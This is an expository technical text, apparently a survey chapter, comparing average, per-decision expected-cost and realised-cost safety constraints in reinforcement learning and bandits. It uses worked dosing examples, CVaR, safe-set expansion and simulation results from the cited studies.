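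A rule that at most 1% of episodes may fail is therefore a constrained Markov decision process with a budget of 0.01. Unlike an ordinary cost budget, it averages a yes-or-no outcome and ignores the size of the harm. It also matters whose failures are averaged. A 1% limit across all patients allows failure to be certain for one patient in every hundred, but a 1% limit for each patient does not.

Counting failures has its own drawback, because it treats a cost just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) deliberately accept this in *SteinGate*, where they cap each episode's cost at the budget so that every overrun counts as equally catastrophic.

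### What a mean can hide

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a simple example with a budget of 25. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have cost 0 and 10 have cost 100. The mean is

(90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10,

well within the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. If a cost of 100 stood for a death, a policy that killed someone in every tenth episode would pass. Chemingui and colleagues call this weakness "expectation myopia".

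A limit on the mean does restrict bad episodes somewhat. Since costs are never negative, a mean of at most 25 means that at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. But it still allows ten episodes in a hundred to have a cost of 250 each, or one in a hundred to have a cost of 2,500.

Tetteh and Fleming measure the bad episodes directly with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst cases, which they define as the worst 10%. With 100 episodes, they average the ten highest costs, which gives 100 in the example. The measure comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to choose investments that keep it low in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. They note that a low CVaR also guarantees a low value at risk, the level that costs exceed only in the worst cases. If the worst 10% of episodes cost 25 on average, at most 10% can cost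 more than 25.

CVaR is still an average, so it too can hide an unusually bad episode. If nine of the ten worst episodes each have a cost of 20 and the tenth has a cost of 70, their mean cost is 25.

### How standard algorithms did in simulation

Tetteh and Fleming tested five widely used algorithms on three navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach goals or press buttons without running into hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the limit is 25 violations. All five algorithms are designed to keep the expected number of violations within this limit, and the three with "Lagrangian" in their names use an adjustable penalty weight.

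The evaluation covered 25 trained policies, with one to four for each combination of task and algorithm. Each policy ran for 100 new episodes after training, so the results do not include harm done during training.

| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% | Worst 10% as a multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
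| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

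The worst tenth of episodes had a safety cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. However, the mean cost is also over the budget in eight of the nine rows. Those policies failed the average-case criterion, so they are poor evidence that it hides danger. Only CPO on PointGoal1 kept its mean cost within the budget while its worst episodes far exceeded it, and it earned about a ninth of the best algorithms' reward.

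A later experiment in the same study is closer to the example of 90 and 10 episodes. On a task called PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 76 and so accounted for about 95% of the total cost. The robot again earned essentially no reward.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1. One let the robot pursue reward only where the algorithm predicted that it could stay safe, and another gave the robot its remaining budget as an input. The third set the penalty weight from the worst recent episodes, and the fourth estimated the worst likely costs of each action. All four failed, with reward falling towards zero as the penalties grew while the mean cost of the worst 10% stayed above roughly 130. They suggest this may be because the hazards lie where the robot has to go to do its task.

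The result was very different on locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to run and the cost is the number of steps on which it exceeds a speed limit. OQ-SAC, the algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming adapted for the study, penalises high predicted costs. It kept the worst 10% within the budget in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. On the HalfCheetah task, the cost of its worst 10% averaged 0 and its reward was 2,868. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher reward, 3,255, but the cost of its worst 10% averaged 597.

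In locomotion tasks, limiting the mean cost could also control the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested a version of OQ-SAC that penalised only the mean predicted cost, and it stayed within the budget on both tasks they tried. SAC-Lagrangian also stayed within the budget in single runs with a stricter target, 10 on one task and 5 on the other. Tetteh and Fleming observe that the worst episodes could be controlled on tasks where a policy could reliably be safe and earn a high reward at the same time. Every OQ-SAC episode they examined on HalfCheetah was within the budget, compared with 7% on PointButton1.

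They are cautious about the cause because the two kinds of task differ in many ways. On every locomotion task, at least one method controlled the worst episodes, while no method did so on any navigation task. Most results come from three training runs, and each estimate of the worst 10% uses only ten episodes.

### Where an average is the right measure

An average works well when only the total matters. Yu and colleagues mention wireless transmission, where the aim is to use as little power as possible while keeping the average delay below a limit. Battery drain depends on the total energy used across all messages, and a slightly late message does little harm if most arrive early.

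A company can likewise earn back the small loss from a mildly bad recommendation, such as a dull advertisement. A limit on every recommendation would slow learning without protecting anyone from serious harm. Even so, the company may need its limit on average loss to hold at every moment, as Wu and colleagues require, because it could run out of cash before the good rounds arrive.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) groups cost, risk and resource use together as quantities to limit on average. An average limit suits resource use best, because savings on one decision make up for waste on another. It suits risk when the question is about a whole system, as when a regulator counts severe incidents across all first-in-human trials or compares crash rates per mile. But a doctor choosing the next patient's dose needs to know the risk to that patient.

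## Keeping the expected harm of every decision below a limit

To protect the next patient, a limit has to apply to the decision about that patient. The expected-cost constraint does this by requiring, in every round t, that

E[cost of the chosen action in the situation of round t] ≤ τ.

Under this rule, a low expected cost for one decision can't offset a high one for another. If τ is 1, an action with an expected cost of 1.2 breaks the constraint even if each of the previous hundred actions had an expected cost of 0.2.

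Two of the four hypothetical cases that met a limit of 30 on mean toxicity fail when the limit applies to the expected cost of each decision. In one, 25 patients received a dose with cost 60, and in the other, patients with poor kidney function received a dose with cost 70. The case of the patient with a 20% chance of a cost of 100 still passes, because the expected cost is 20. Dragazis and Pacchiano rule out such cases by limiting the realised cost instead.

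In the fourth case, the learner estimates a 75% chance that a dose's expected harm is 10 and a 25% chance that it is 80. Since a learner can't be certain of an expected harm it estimates from data, the constraint has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ′, where δ′ is the probability that the learner's estimates are wrong. If δ′ is 5%, the learner can't use this dose until it has better evidence.

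### Raising a dose step by step

Suppose a drug's expected harm is proportional to its dose, with each milligram adding 0.04. The limit on expected harm is 1, so the highest permitted dose is 25 mg. The actual harm to patients varies around the expected harm with a standard deviation of 0.3. The doctors don't know the harm per milligram, and at first they know only that 10 mg is safe.

The doctors give nine patients 10 mg each, and the average harm is 0.4, exactly what the true rate implies. The standard error of this average, which measures how far it typically lies from the true value, is 0.3/√9 = 0.1. Dividing by 10 mg gives an estimated rate of 0.04 per mg with a standard error of 0.01. To be careful, the doctors add two standard errors and assume a rate of 0.06. The highest dose they can allow is then 1/0.06, or about 16.7 mg.

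The next nine patients receive that dose. The standard error of the rate is now 0.3 divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared doses:

0.3 / √(9 × 10² + 9 × 16.7²) ≈ 0.0051.

With a margin of two of these standard errors, the assumed rate falls to about 0.0503 and the permitted dose rises to 19.9 mg. The table shows the rest of the trial, again supposing that the results match the true rate.

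| Patients | Dose (mg) | True expected cost | Assumed rate afterwards (per mg) | Highest dose allowed next (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.0600 | 16.7 |
| 10–18 | 16.7 | 0.67 | 0.0503 | 19.9 |
| 19–27 | 19.9 | 0.80 | 0.0472 | 21.2 |
| 28–36 | 21.2 | 0.85 | 0.0457 | 21.9 |
| 37–45 | 21.9 | 0.87 | 0.0448 | 22.3 |

Researchers call this safe-set expansion. The set of actions that the data show to be safe grows from the known safe action, and the learner chooses only from this set. The steps get smaller as the dose approaches 25 mg, which it never reaches.

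Doctors also learn more from each patient at higher doses, because the effect of the drug grows while the random variation stays the same. If all 45 patients had received 10 mg, the same calculation would give a maximum dose of only 20.4 mg. The doctors would need about 153 patients at 10 mg to raise the maximum to 22.3 mg.

The first step goes wrong if the first nine patients happen to do so well that even the cautious rate is too low. This happens when their average harm is below 0.2, which is two standard errors below the true value and has a probability of about 2.3% if the variation is normally distributed. With an average of 0.15, the doctors would assume a rate of 0.035 and allow 28.6 mg, whose true expected harm is 1.14. All of the next nine patients could then receive too much.

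So with a δ′ of 2.3%, no patient gets an excessive dose in most trials, but a whole group does in a few. The 2.3% is not the share of patients who get an excessive dose. Published algorithms generally use intervals wider than two standard errors, so that the intervals are likely to be right in all rounds at once.

### Starting from an established treatment

Khezeli and Bitar state their constraint in terms of benefit, with a low reward in place of a high cost. An action in their model can be a mixture of treatments. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of the amounts in the mixture, and the learner doesn't know the weights. They require that in every round

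P(expected reward of the chosen action ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ′.

The expected reward of a given mixture is a fixed number, but the learner's choice of mixture is random because it depends on earlier patients' results. The expected reward of the chosen mixture is therefore also random, so it has some probability of being high enough.

The learner knows a baseline action whose expected reward is at least b₀, and b must be lower than b₀. Khezeli and Bitar call the difference, b₀ − b, an "exploration budget", the expected reward that the learner may give up in one round to gain information. The learner can't save unused budget for later rounds, as it can in conservative bandits, which limit the cumulative loss.

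In each round, their algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the weights from all the results so far, along with a region that contains the true weights with high probability.
2. It finds the greedy mixture, which would be the best one if the estimates were exactly right.
3. It uses the greedy mixture if even its lowest plausible reward is at least b and the data so far are informative enough. The amount of information it demands grows as √t.
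4. Otherwise it explores, by replacing a small part of a safe mixture with a randomly chosen one. The safe mixture is the baseline until the algorithm finds another whose lowest plausible reward is at least b₀.

In their simulation, the baseline has an expected reward of 2.24, and b is 80% of that, about 1.79. The algorithm replaces 22.4% of the baseline when it explores. The worst mixture available has an expected reward of only 0.4, but blending it into the baseline still gives

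0.776 × 2.24 + 0.224 × 0.4 ≈ 1.83,

which is above b. The algorithm can therefore learn about a very poor treatment without ever giving anyone that treatment alone. This works only if effects are proportional to amounts, so that a fifth of a harmful treatment does a fifth of the harm.

A learner that always used the baseline would meet the constraint, but if a better action exists, its regret would grow in proportion to T. Khezeli and Bitar prove that their algorithm's expected regret grows at most in proportion to √T log T. The algorithm explores in roughly √T of the rounds, and in the others its loss per round shrinks roughly in proportion to (log t)/√t as its estimates improve. Even without a safety constraint, no algorithm can guarantee slower growth than √T in this kind of problem, so the constraint has little effect on the long-run rate.

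The algorithms in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* fall back on cautious, baseline-like actions in only about log T of T rounds. When T is one million, the natural logarithm of T is about 14, while √T is 1,000, although the constants in front of these terms also matter.

Meeting the limit in every round also guarantees the cumulative limit of conservative bandits. Let b = (1 − α)b₀, where α is the share of the baseline reward b₀ that the learner may lose. If the expected reward is at least b in each of t rounds, the total is at least t(1 − α)b₀, as the cumulative limit requires. For this to hold throughout a run, the failure probabilities of the separate rounds must add up to no more than the failure probability allowed for the whole run.

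The converse is false, because a learner that has built up a large enough surplus can have rounds that yield nothing and still keep its overall guarantee. This is how Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm could keep its own guarantee while breaking Khezeli and Bitar's limit in the simulation.

A per-decision limit can still average over people if one decision affects several of them. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) studies a network of learners that choose one action together in each round. The limit applies to the mean of their expected rewards. If the learners were two hospitals with a baseline of 0.5 each, a treatment policy with an expected reward of 0.8 in one hospital and 0.2 in the other would pass, because the mean is still 0.5.

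### Optimism about benefit and pessimism about harm

Safe-set expansion goes back at least to the SafeOpt algorithm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) applies SafeOpt to electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords. The learner searches for the electrode settings that produce the strongest muscle response, and every setting it tries must produce a response above a threshold, because bad settings are often painful and can set back rehabilitation.

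SafeOpt needs at least one safe setting to start with and a limit L on how fast the response can change between similar settings. If the threshold is 1, L is 0.2 per unit of distance and the response at one setting is at least 1.6, then every setting within 3 units of it is safe. SafeOpt can then use each new setting to identify safe neighbours.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt chooses between settings that might be the best and settings whose results might prove further settings safe. It tries the most uncertain setting from either group. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that always picked the most promising setting in the safe set. This rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the set whose results would have shown that better settings were safe.

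SafeOpt provably chooses only safe settings and comes close to the best setting it can reach, both with high probability. If the best setting overall lies beyond a band of unsafe ones, SafeOpt won't find it. In tests based on 351 stimulations of rats, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable settings, while an optimistic algorithm without a safety rule soon chose unsafe ones.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes how a related algorithm, StageOpt, was used in therapy for tetraplegic patients. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. The main danger in this clinical test was pain or a setback rather than death.

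SafeOpt came with no bound on regret. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) proved one for problems in which reward and harm are both linear. The learner begins with random actions from a small set that is safe for every possible value of the unknown weights. It computes this set in advance from a known limit on the size of the weights. It then picks the most promising action among those that its data show to be safe.

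Over T rounds, the regret grows roughly as √T if the best permitted action lies below the limit by a known margin, and as T^(2/3) if it lies exactly on the limit. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The second case matters for dosing, because the best permitted dose lies on the limit whenever a higher dose always does more good.

The algorithm in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) has no separate random phase. Like the later algorithm of Dragazis and Pacchiano, it uses pessimistic estimates of harm and optimistic estimates of reward. Among the actions whose highest plausible harm is at most τ, it chooses the one with the highest plausible reward.

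Ordinary optimism relies on having the best action among the candidates. If the learner picks something else, that action must look at least as good as the best one really is. With a safety rule, the best permitted action may be missing, as 25 mg was throughout the dosing example. Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by making the learner more optimistic about reward than its data justify. They widen the usual confidence intervals for reward by a factor of

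1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀),

where r₀ and c₀ are the expected reward and cost of the known safe action and 1 is the highest possible expected reward. The wider intervals make little-known actions more attractive, so the learner tries more of them, and their results help it to expand the safe set.

The bound on regret rises with this factor, which depends heavily on the safe action. If r₀ is 0.5 and τ is 0.3, the factor is 5 when the safe action's expected harm is 0.05 and 11 when it is 0.2. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough run, no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)² in the worst case. Halving the gap between the safe action's expected harm and the limit therefore quadruples this minimum, which makes a treatment that is only just safe a poor starting point.

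They call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" because the constraint applies from the first round. The actions must also provide information about one another. A learner can go from 10 mg to 16.7 mg because the lower dose gives evidence about the higher one. If drugs A and B are unrelated, giving A to any number of patients won't show whether B is safe, and the first patient given B could be harmed.

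For such cases, Pacchiano and colleagues offer a weaker constraint, which averages over the learner's own random choices. Suppose the limit is 0.3, drug A has an expected harm of 0.1, and the learner knows only that drug B's harm can't exceed 1. The learner could give drug B with a probability of 22%, because 0.78 × 0.1 + 0.22 × 1 is just under 0.3. Every patient's expected harm is within the limit before the drug is chosen, but a patient who is then given drug B may face an expected harm of up to 1.

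### When decisions change what comes next

In a control problem, the learner can treat choosing a policy for a whole episode, such as a journey or a course of treatment, as one decision. Methods in several papers from 2026 therefore limit the expected total harm in every episode, even while the learner is still exploring.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) start with a rough model of how the system behaves and a bound on the model's error. Their algorithm draws many versions of the system consistent with both, and runs a policy only if the expected harm stays below a slightly tightened limit in every version. With enough versions, at least one is very likely to be close to the real system, and the tightening makes up for the remaining difference.

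They prove that, with high probability, the policy in every episode meets the limit. The proof requires at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, under every version of the system that seemed possible at the start. They also note that the limit on expected cost is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d".

Vignola and colleagues tested the method on a fast remote-controlled car that had to drive round an obstacle made of tyres. They measured harm as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout, whereas a version that relied on the average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training. The test supports the idea more than the theorem, because the proof covers Gaussian processes, a statistical model of smooth functions, and the car used a group of neural networks.

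*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) keeps a trusted policy ready to take over in the middle of an episode. The learner adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm the trusted policy would cause in the rest of the episode, and the trusted policy takes over when the total reaches the limit. If the limit is 10, for example, it has to take over at once when the car has caused 4 units of harm and the trusted policy might cause 6 more.

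*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses an algorithm that chooses at random between a known safe policy and a promising new one at the start of each episode. Suppose the limit is 1, the safe policy has an expected harm of 0.4 and the new one might have an expected harm of 1.6. The algorithm then uses each with probability one half, because the average of 0.4 and 1.6 is 1. As with the two drugs, the limit holds only before the random choice, and an episode that gets the new policy may have an expected harm well above it.

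Their main contribution concerns a starting policy that is only just safe. Let g be the margin by which this policy meets the limit, and G the largest margin that any policy could have. The regret of several earlier algorithms grew roughly as √T/g. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first searches, safely, for a policy with a margin of at least half of G and then uses that policy as its new baseline. Its regret grows roughly as

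√T/G + 1/(g × G).

If g is 0.01, G is 0.5 and there are 10,000 episodes, the older expression gives 10,000 and the new one gives 400, ignoring constants and logarithms. There is a proof that no safe algorithm can improve on the new rate except by constant or logarithmic factors. A barely safe starting point therefore need not slow the learner permanently, if a safer policy exists and the learner is able to look for it.

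An episode can stay within its overall limit even if it contains a dangerous moment, as long as enough of the others are harmless. Vignola and colleagues leave limits on each state to future work, but *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the limit to every step. Some related work assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. This paper assumes only that some safe policy exists from the initial state, which is more realistic for driving, where a harmless action can lead to a state with no safe action. Since the learner isn't given the safe policy in advance, it isn't guaranteed to meet the limit from the first step.

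All of these limits apply to expected harm. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers a requirement that the system stay within a set of safe states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

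## Keeping the actual outcome of every decision below a limit

A patient suffers the toxicity that occurs, which can be far above the mean. The realised-cost constraint therefore limits the outcome itself. In every round, it requires that

P(cost ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the tolerated probability that chance pushes the outcome over the threshold. The case of the patient with a 20% chance of a cost of 100, which met a limit of 30 on expected cost, fails the same limit on realised cost for any δ below 20%.

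Pacchiano and colleagues also guarantee safety "with high probability", but only for the expected cost. A learner with perfect estimates would always meet their constraint, yet the actual cost could still exceed τ for half of its patients.

A limit on expected harm differs from a limit on the probability of harm only when harm comes in degrees. If harm either happens or doesn't, and is counted as 1 or 0, its expected value is its probability.

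Neither the expected-cost constraint nor the realised-cost constraint is always stricter. Suppose a dose has a 0.5% chance of a cost of 10,000 and otherwise has zero cost. Its expected cost is 50, so it breaks a limit of 30 on expected cost. But it meets the realised-cost constraint with δ = 1%, because that constraint limits how often the cost exceeds τ, not by how much.

### When a larger dose is also less predictable

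In the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, the cost of treating a patient is

cost = g(dose) × (h + ξ).

Here h is the patient's mean harm at the full dose, which depends on the patient's measurements, and ξ (xi) is random noise with a mean of zero. The function g describes how the effect grows with the dose, from 0 for no drug to 1 for the full dose. It is known in advance, for example from earlier studies. The reward has the same form, with its own mean and noise.

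Because g multiplies the whole bracket, a larger dose raises both the mean harm and its standard deviation. For example, suppose g(dose) = dose, h = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A dose of 0.2 then has a mean harm of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the full dose of 1 has a mean harm of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Statisticians call noise heteroscedastic when its spread changes. Dragazis and Pacchiano expect this kind of noise in driving and robotics as well as in medicine. A car may be less predictable at high speed, and friction and sensor errors make it harder to predict where a fast-moving robot arm will end up.

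With τ = 1, the expected-cost rule allows the full dose in this example because its mean cost is exactly 1. If the noise is symmetric, the patient's actual cost exceeds the limit half the time.

### Deriving a safe dose

If the learner knew the exact distribution of the noise, it could work out directly how high a dose meets the constraint. Dragazis and Pacchiano assume only that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large deviations are no more likely than a normal distribution of a given width would suggest. Formally, noise ξ is sub-Gaussian with scale κ (kappa) if, for every number s,

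E[e^(sξ)] ≤ e^(s²κ²/2).

The two sides are equal for a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation κ. Noise that always stays between −κ and κ also qualifies. Exponentially distributed noise does not, because its large values are too common.

The definition leads to a limit on large deviations through Markov's inequality. This says that a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. Applied to e^(sξ), for any positive s, it gives

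P(ξ ≥ x) = P(e^(sξ) ≥ e^(sx)) ≤ E[e^(sξ)] / e^(sx) ≤ e^(s²κ²/2 − sx).

The right-hand side is smallest when s = x/κ², so

P(ξ ≥ x) ≤ e^(−x²/(2κ²)).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for x gives the noise margin, κ√(2 ln(1/δ)). The noise exceeds this margin with a probability of at most δ. The actual cost therefore stays within the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

g(dose) × (h + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

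In the example, κ is 0.5. With δ = 1%, the noise margin is 0.5 × 3.03 ≈ 1.52, and the highest dose that meets the condition is 1/(1 + 1.52), or about 0.40. So the realised-cost rule allows only two-fifths of the dose allowed by the expected-cost rule.

Lowering δ reduces the permitted dose only slowly, because the margin grows with the square root of a logarithm. The permitted dose is 0.45 at δ = 5%, 0.35 at 0.1% and 0.28 at one in a million.

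### The price of not knowing the distribution

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it may rule out doses that are safe enough. The number it rules out depends on the learner's information about the noise. In every row of the table, the standard deviation is 0.5 and δ is 1%. The last row uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation.

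| What the learner knows about the noise | Margin in standard deviations | Permitted dose | Actual violation rate if the noise is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is normal | 2.33 | 0.46 | 1% |
| It is sub-Gaussian with scale 0.5 | 3.03 | 0.40 | 0.12% |
| Only its mean and standard deviation | 9.95 | 0.17 | practically zero |

If the noise is normal, the sub-Gaussian rule makes the patient's dose about a seventh smaller than it needs to be, and violations are eight times rarer than the designer asked for. The loss can be larger with other kinds of noise. If the noise is either +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the cost can never exceed 1.5 times the dose, so a dose of 0.67 would be perfectly safe, but the sub-Gaussian rule still allows only 0.40.

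### Why a lower limit on expected cost would not do the same

If the noise had the same spread for every action, a designer could get the same protection by lowering the limit on expected cost. With a noise scale of 0.1, for example, the margin would be about 0.3, so keeping the expected cost below 0.7 would meet the realised-cost constraint for every patient.

No single lower limit works when the spread depends on the dose. The next table compares three patients who differ in their mean harm at the full dose, again with τ = 1, δ = 1% and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

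| Mean harm at full dose | Dose under the expected-cost rule | Chance of exceeding τ at that dose | Dose under the realised-cost rule | Expected cost at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 5.5% | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.66 |

Under the realised-cost rule, all three patients have the same 0.12% probability of exceeding the threshold, but their expected costs range from 0.12 to 0.66. The patient with a mean harm of 0.2 needs the lowest expected cost because most of the danger to this patient comes from chance. If doctors limited everyone's expected cost to 0.12, the patient with a mean harm of 3 would get a dose of only 0.04.

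### Two probabilities of being wrong

So far, the example has treated h as known, but a real learner has to estimate it. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore use δ′ for the probability that the estimates are wrong, and δ only for the noise in the current patient's response.

More data reduce the allowance for estimation error, but the noise margin stays at 1.52 however many patients the learner has treated.

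Adding the two probabilities gives a single limit for one decision. If δ and δ′ are both 1%, the chance that a given patient's cost exceeds τ is at most 2%. Dragazis and Pacchiano keep δ and δ′ separate to make their different roles clear.

### The algorithm, step by step

Their algorithm, High Probability Constrained UCB, starts without any results. It knows only an upper bound on how large h could be for any patient. If that bound is 2, the first patient in the example gets a dose of 1/(2 + 1.52), or about 0.28. For each later patient, the algorithm goes through these steps:

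1. It divides every earlier reward and cost by g of the dose that produced it. This removes the effect of the dose and leaves the patient's own mean plus noise.
2. It fits two linear formulas to these numbers, one that predicts benefit from a patient's measurements and one that predicts harm. Around each formula's weights, it builds a confidence region.
3. It computes the highest mean harm that the confidence region allows for the new patient. The allowance for error is larger if earlier patients had very different measurements.
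4. It adds the noise margin and divides τ by the sum. The result is the highest permitted value of g(dose), up to a maximum of 1.
5. It computes the highest plausible benefit for the patient. If this is positive, the algorithm gives the highest permitted dose, and if it is negative, it gives no drug.

Suppose the new patient's true mean harm is 1, the algorithm estimates 1.1, and the allowance for error is 0.4. The highest plausible mean harm is 1.5, so the dose is 1/(1.5 + 1.52) ≈ 0.33. If later data bring the estimate to 1.0 and the allowance to 0.1, a similar patient gets a dose of about 0.38. As long as the confidence region contains the true weights, the dose approaches 0.40 from below.

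The final step always picks either zero or the highest permitted dose, because g always rises with the dose, so a higher dose increases any expected benefit and any expected loss. Dragazis and Pacchiano use the same curve g for benefit and harm, but say separate curves would add no theoretical difficulty.

Unlike Pacchiano and colleagues, they do not ask the user to supply a known safe action. But their model includes one anyway, because they assume that a dose of zero always has a cost of zero. This assumption is unrealistic where doing nothing is dangerous.

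Dividing by g also makes learning easier than it may be in a real trial. After the division, the noise has the same spread whether the dose was 0.01 or 1, so the algorithm learns as much about a drug's harm from a tiny dose as from a full one, though it learns nothing from a dose of zero. In practice, a blood test has some measurement error at any dose, and dividing a result by 0.01 would multiply that error by a hundred.

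When noise depends on the action, the choice of action also affects how quickly a learner gains information. *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (2018) gives an example in which every action has a quiet and a noisy version. Both have the same average reward, but the quiet one gives clearer information. If small doses gave noisier information about a drug, a cautious learner would have to choose between protecting the current patient and learning quickly.

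### What regret leaves out

Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that the regret grows at most roughly as d√T, where d is the number of measurements per patient. Part of the regret comes from optimism about the benefit, and the rest comes from doses that are too low because the algorithm overestimates harm. In any round, g of the chosen dose falls short of the highest safe value by at most the overestimate divided by τ, so this loss shrinks as the estimates improve. A version for non-linear formulas replaces d with the eluder dimension, which measures how many situations the learner can meet in a row without being able to predict each outcome well from the earlier ones.

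The bound does not depend on δ. A stricter safety level can still worsen results, but the bound does not include that loss because the ideal decision-maker in the comparison has to obey the same level.

Suppose each of 1,000 patients has a mean harm of 1 and would gain 1 unit of benefit on average from the full dose. The expected-cost rule allows a total benefit of 1,000. A perfectly informed learner under the realised-cost rule gives everyone a dose of 0.40 and achieves a total of about 400. Its regret is zero, although its patients give up about 600 units of benefit in return for fewer high costs.

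Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to exceed the threshold. A 50% risk of organ failure is plainly unacceptable, but many patients would accept a 50% risk of a day of nausea to get the higher dose.

### How often the algorithm exceeded the limit in tests

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that limits only the expected cost, as Pacchiano and colleagues do. They simulated patients with random measurements and random true weights, for ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1. They repeated each 10,000-round run with five random seeds.

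| Threshold τ | Violations with the realised-cost rule | Violations with the expected-cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 23.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 20.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 13.2% |

The realised-cost algorithm exceeded the threshold in about 2 of 10,000 rounds (0.02%), and the expected-cost algorithm exceeded it in 1,300 to 2,400. Dragazis and Pacchiano do not state which δ or noise scale they used, so readers cannot tell how close 0.02% is to the tolerated rate.

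The model's set-up explains much of the pattern. If the highest safe dose is below the maximum, the chance of exceeding τ at that dose depends only on the noise margin. Changing τ therefore changes the dose but not the risk, which fits the constant 0.02%.

The simulated measurements and weights both have length 1, so no patient's mean cost can exceed 1. The expected-cost rule therefore permits any dose for any patient when τ = 1. Every violation in the row for τ = 1 came from chance, which the rule ignores.

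The overall rates may also understate the risk to treated patients. In the simulation, the drug's expected reward is negative for about half of the patients, so their best dose is zero even without a safety limit. If the expected-cost algorithm also gave these patients nothing, it exceeded the limit for nearly half of the patients it treated at τ = 0.1 and about a quarter at τ = 1.

These results show that the algorithm works when patients behave exactly as its equations assume. They do not compare how much patients benefited under the two rules.

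For their test on real data, Dragazis and Pacchiano used NASA's records of ageing lithium-ion batteries, because large medical datasets with detailed patient information are hard to obtain. They treated the electric current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. A language model turned the previous five time steps into a list of 2,048 numbers, which served as the context.

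They fitted a linear formula to about half of the records and treated it as the truth when they ran the algorithm on the rest. They reported only regret for this test, so the results do not show how often a battery would have become too hot. Because the formula was linear, the test also could not show what happens when the linear assumption is wrong.

### When each action shapes the next state

In a control problem such as driving, a random disturbance like a gust of wind can still affect the car several seconds later. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) proves a guarantee for the constrained linear quadratic regulator, a standard model of such problems.

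In this model, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus a random disturbance. The weights are unknown to the learner. The learner aims to minimize a penalty that grows with the squares of the system's deviation from a target and of the control effort. Control engineers call this penalty the cost. It takes the place of the reward here, and a separate constraint covers safety.

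That constraint requires, at every step, that

P(a · z ≤ β) ≥ 1 − δ,

where z lists the current state and control input, a is a list of weights that picks out the quantity to limit, and β is the limit. For a car in a lane, a · z could be the distance from the centre towards one edge. If there are several limits, each must hold separately, so a 1% tolerance at each edge allows up to a 2% chance of crossing one or the other.

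Suppose the controller leaves 80% of the car's sideways deviation after each step and removes the rest, while a new normal disturbance with a standard deviation of 15 cm arrives. In the long run, the variance v of the deviation must satisfy

v = 0.8² × v + 15²,

which gives v = 625 and a standard deviation of 25 cm. If the limit is 60 cm, the car exceeds it on that side 0.8% of the time, which meets the constraint with δ = 1%. A gentler controller that leaves 90% of the deviation has a long-run standard deviation of 34 cm and exceeds the limit 4% of the time. The controller's choices thus affect the spread of later outcomes as well as the next one.

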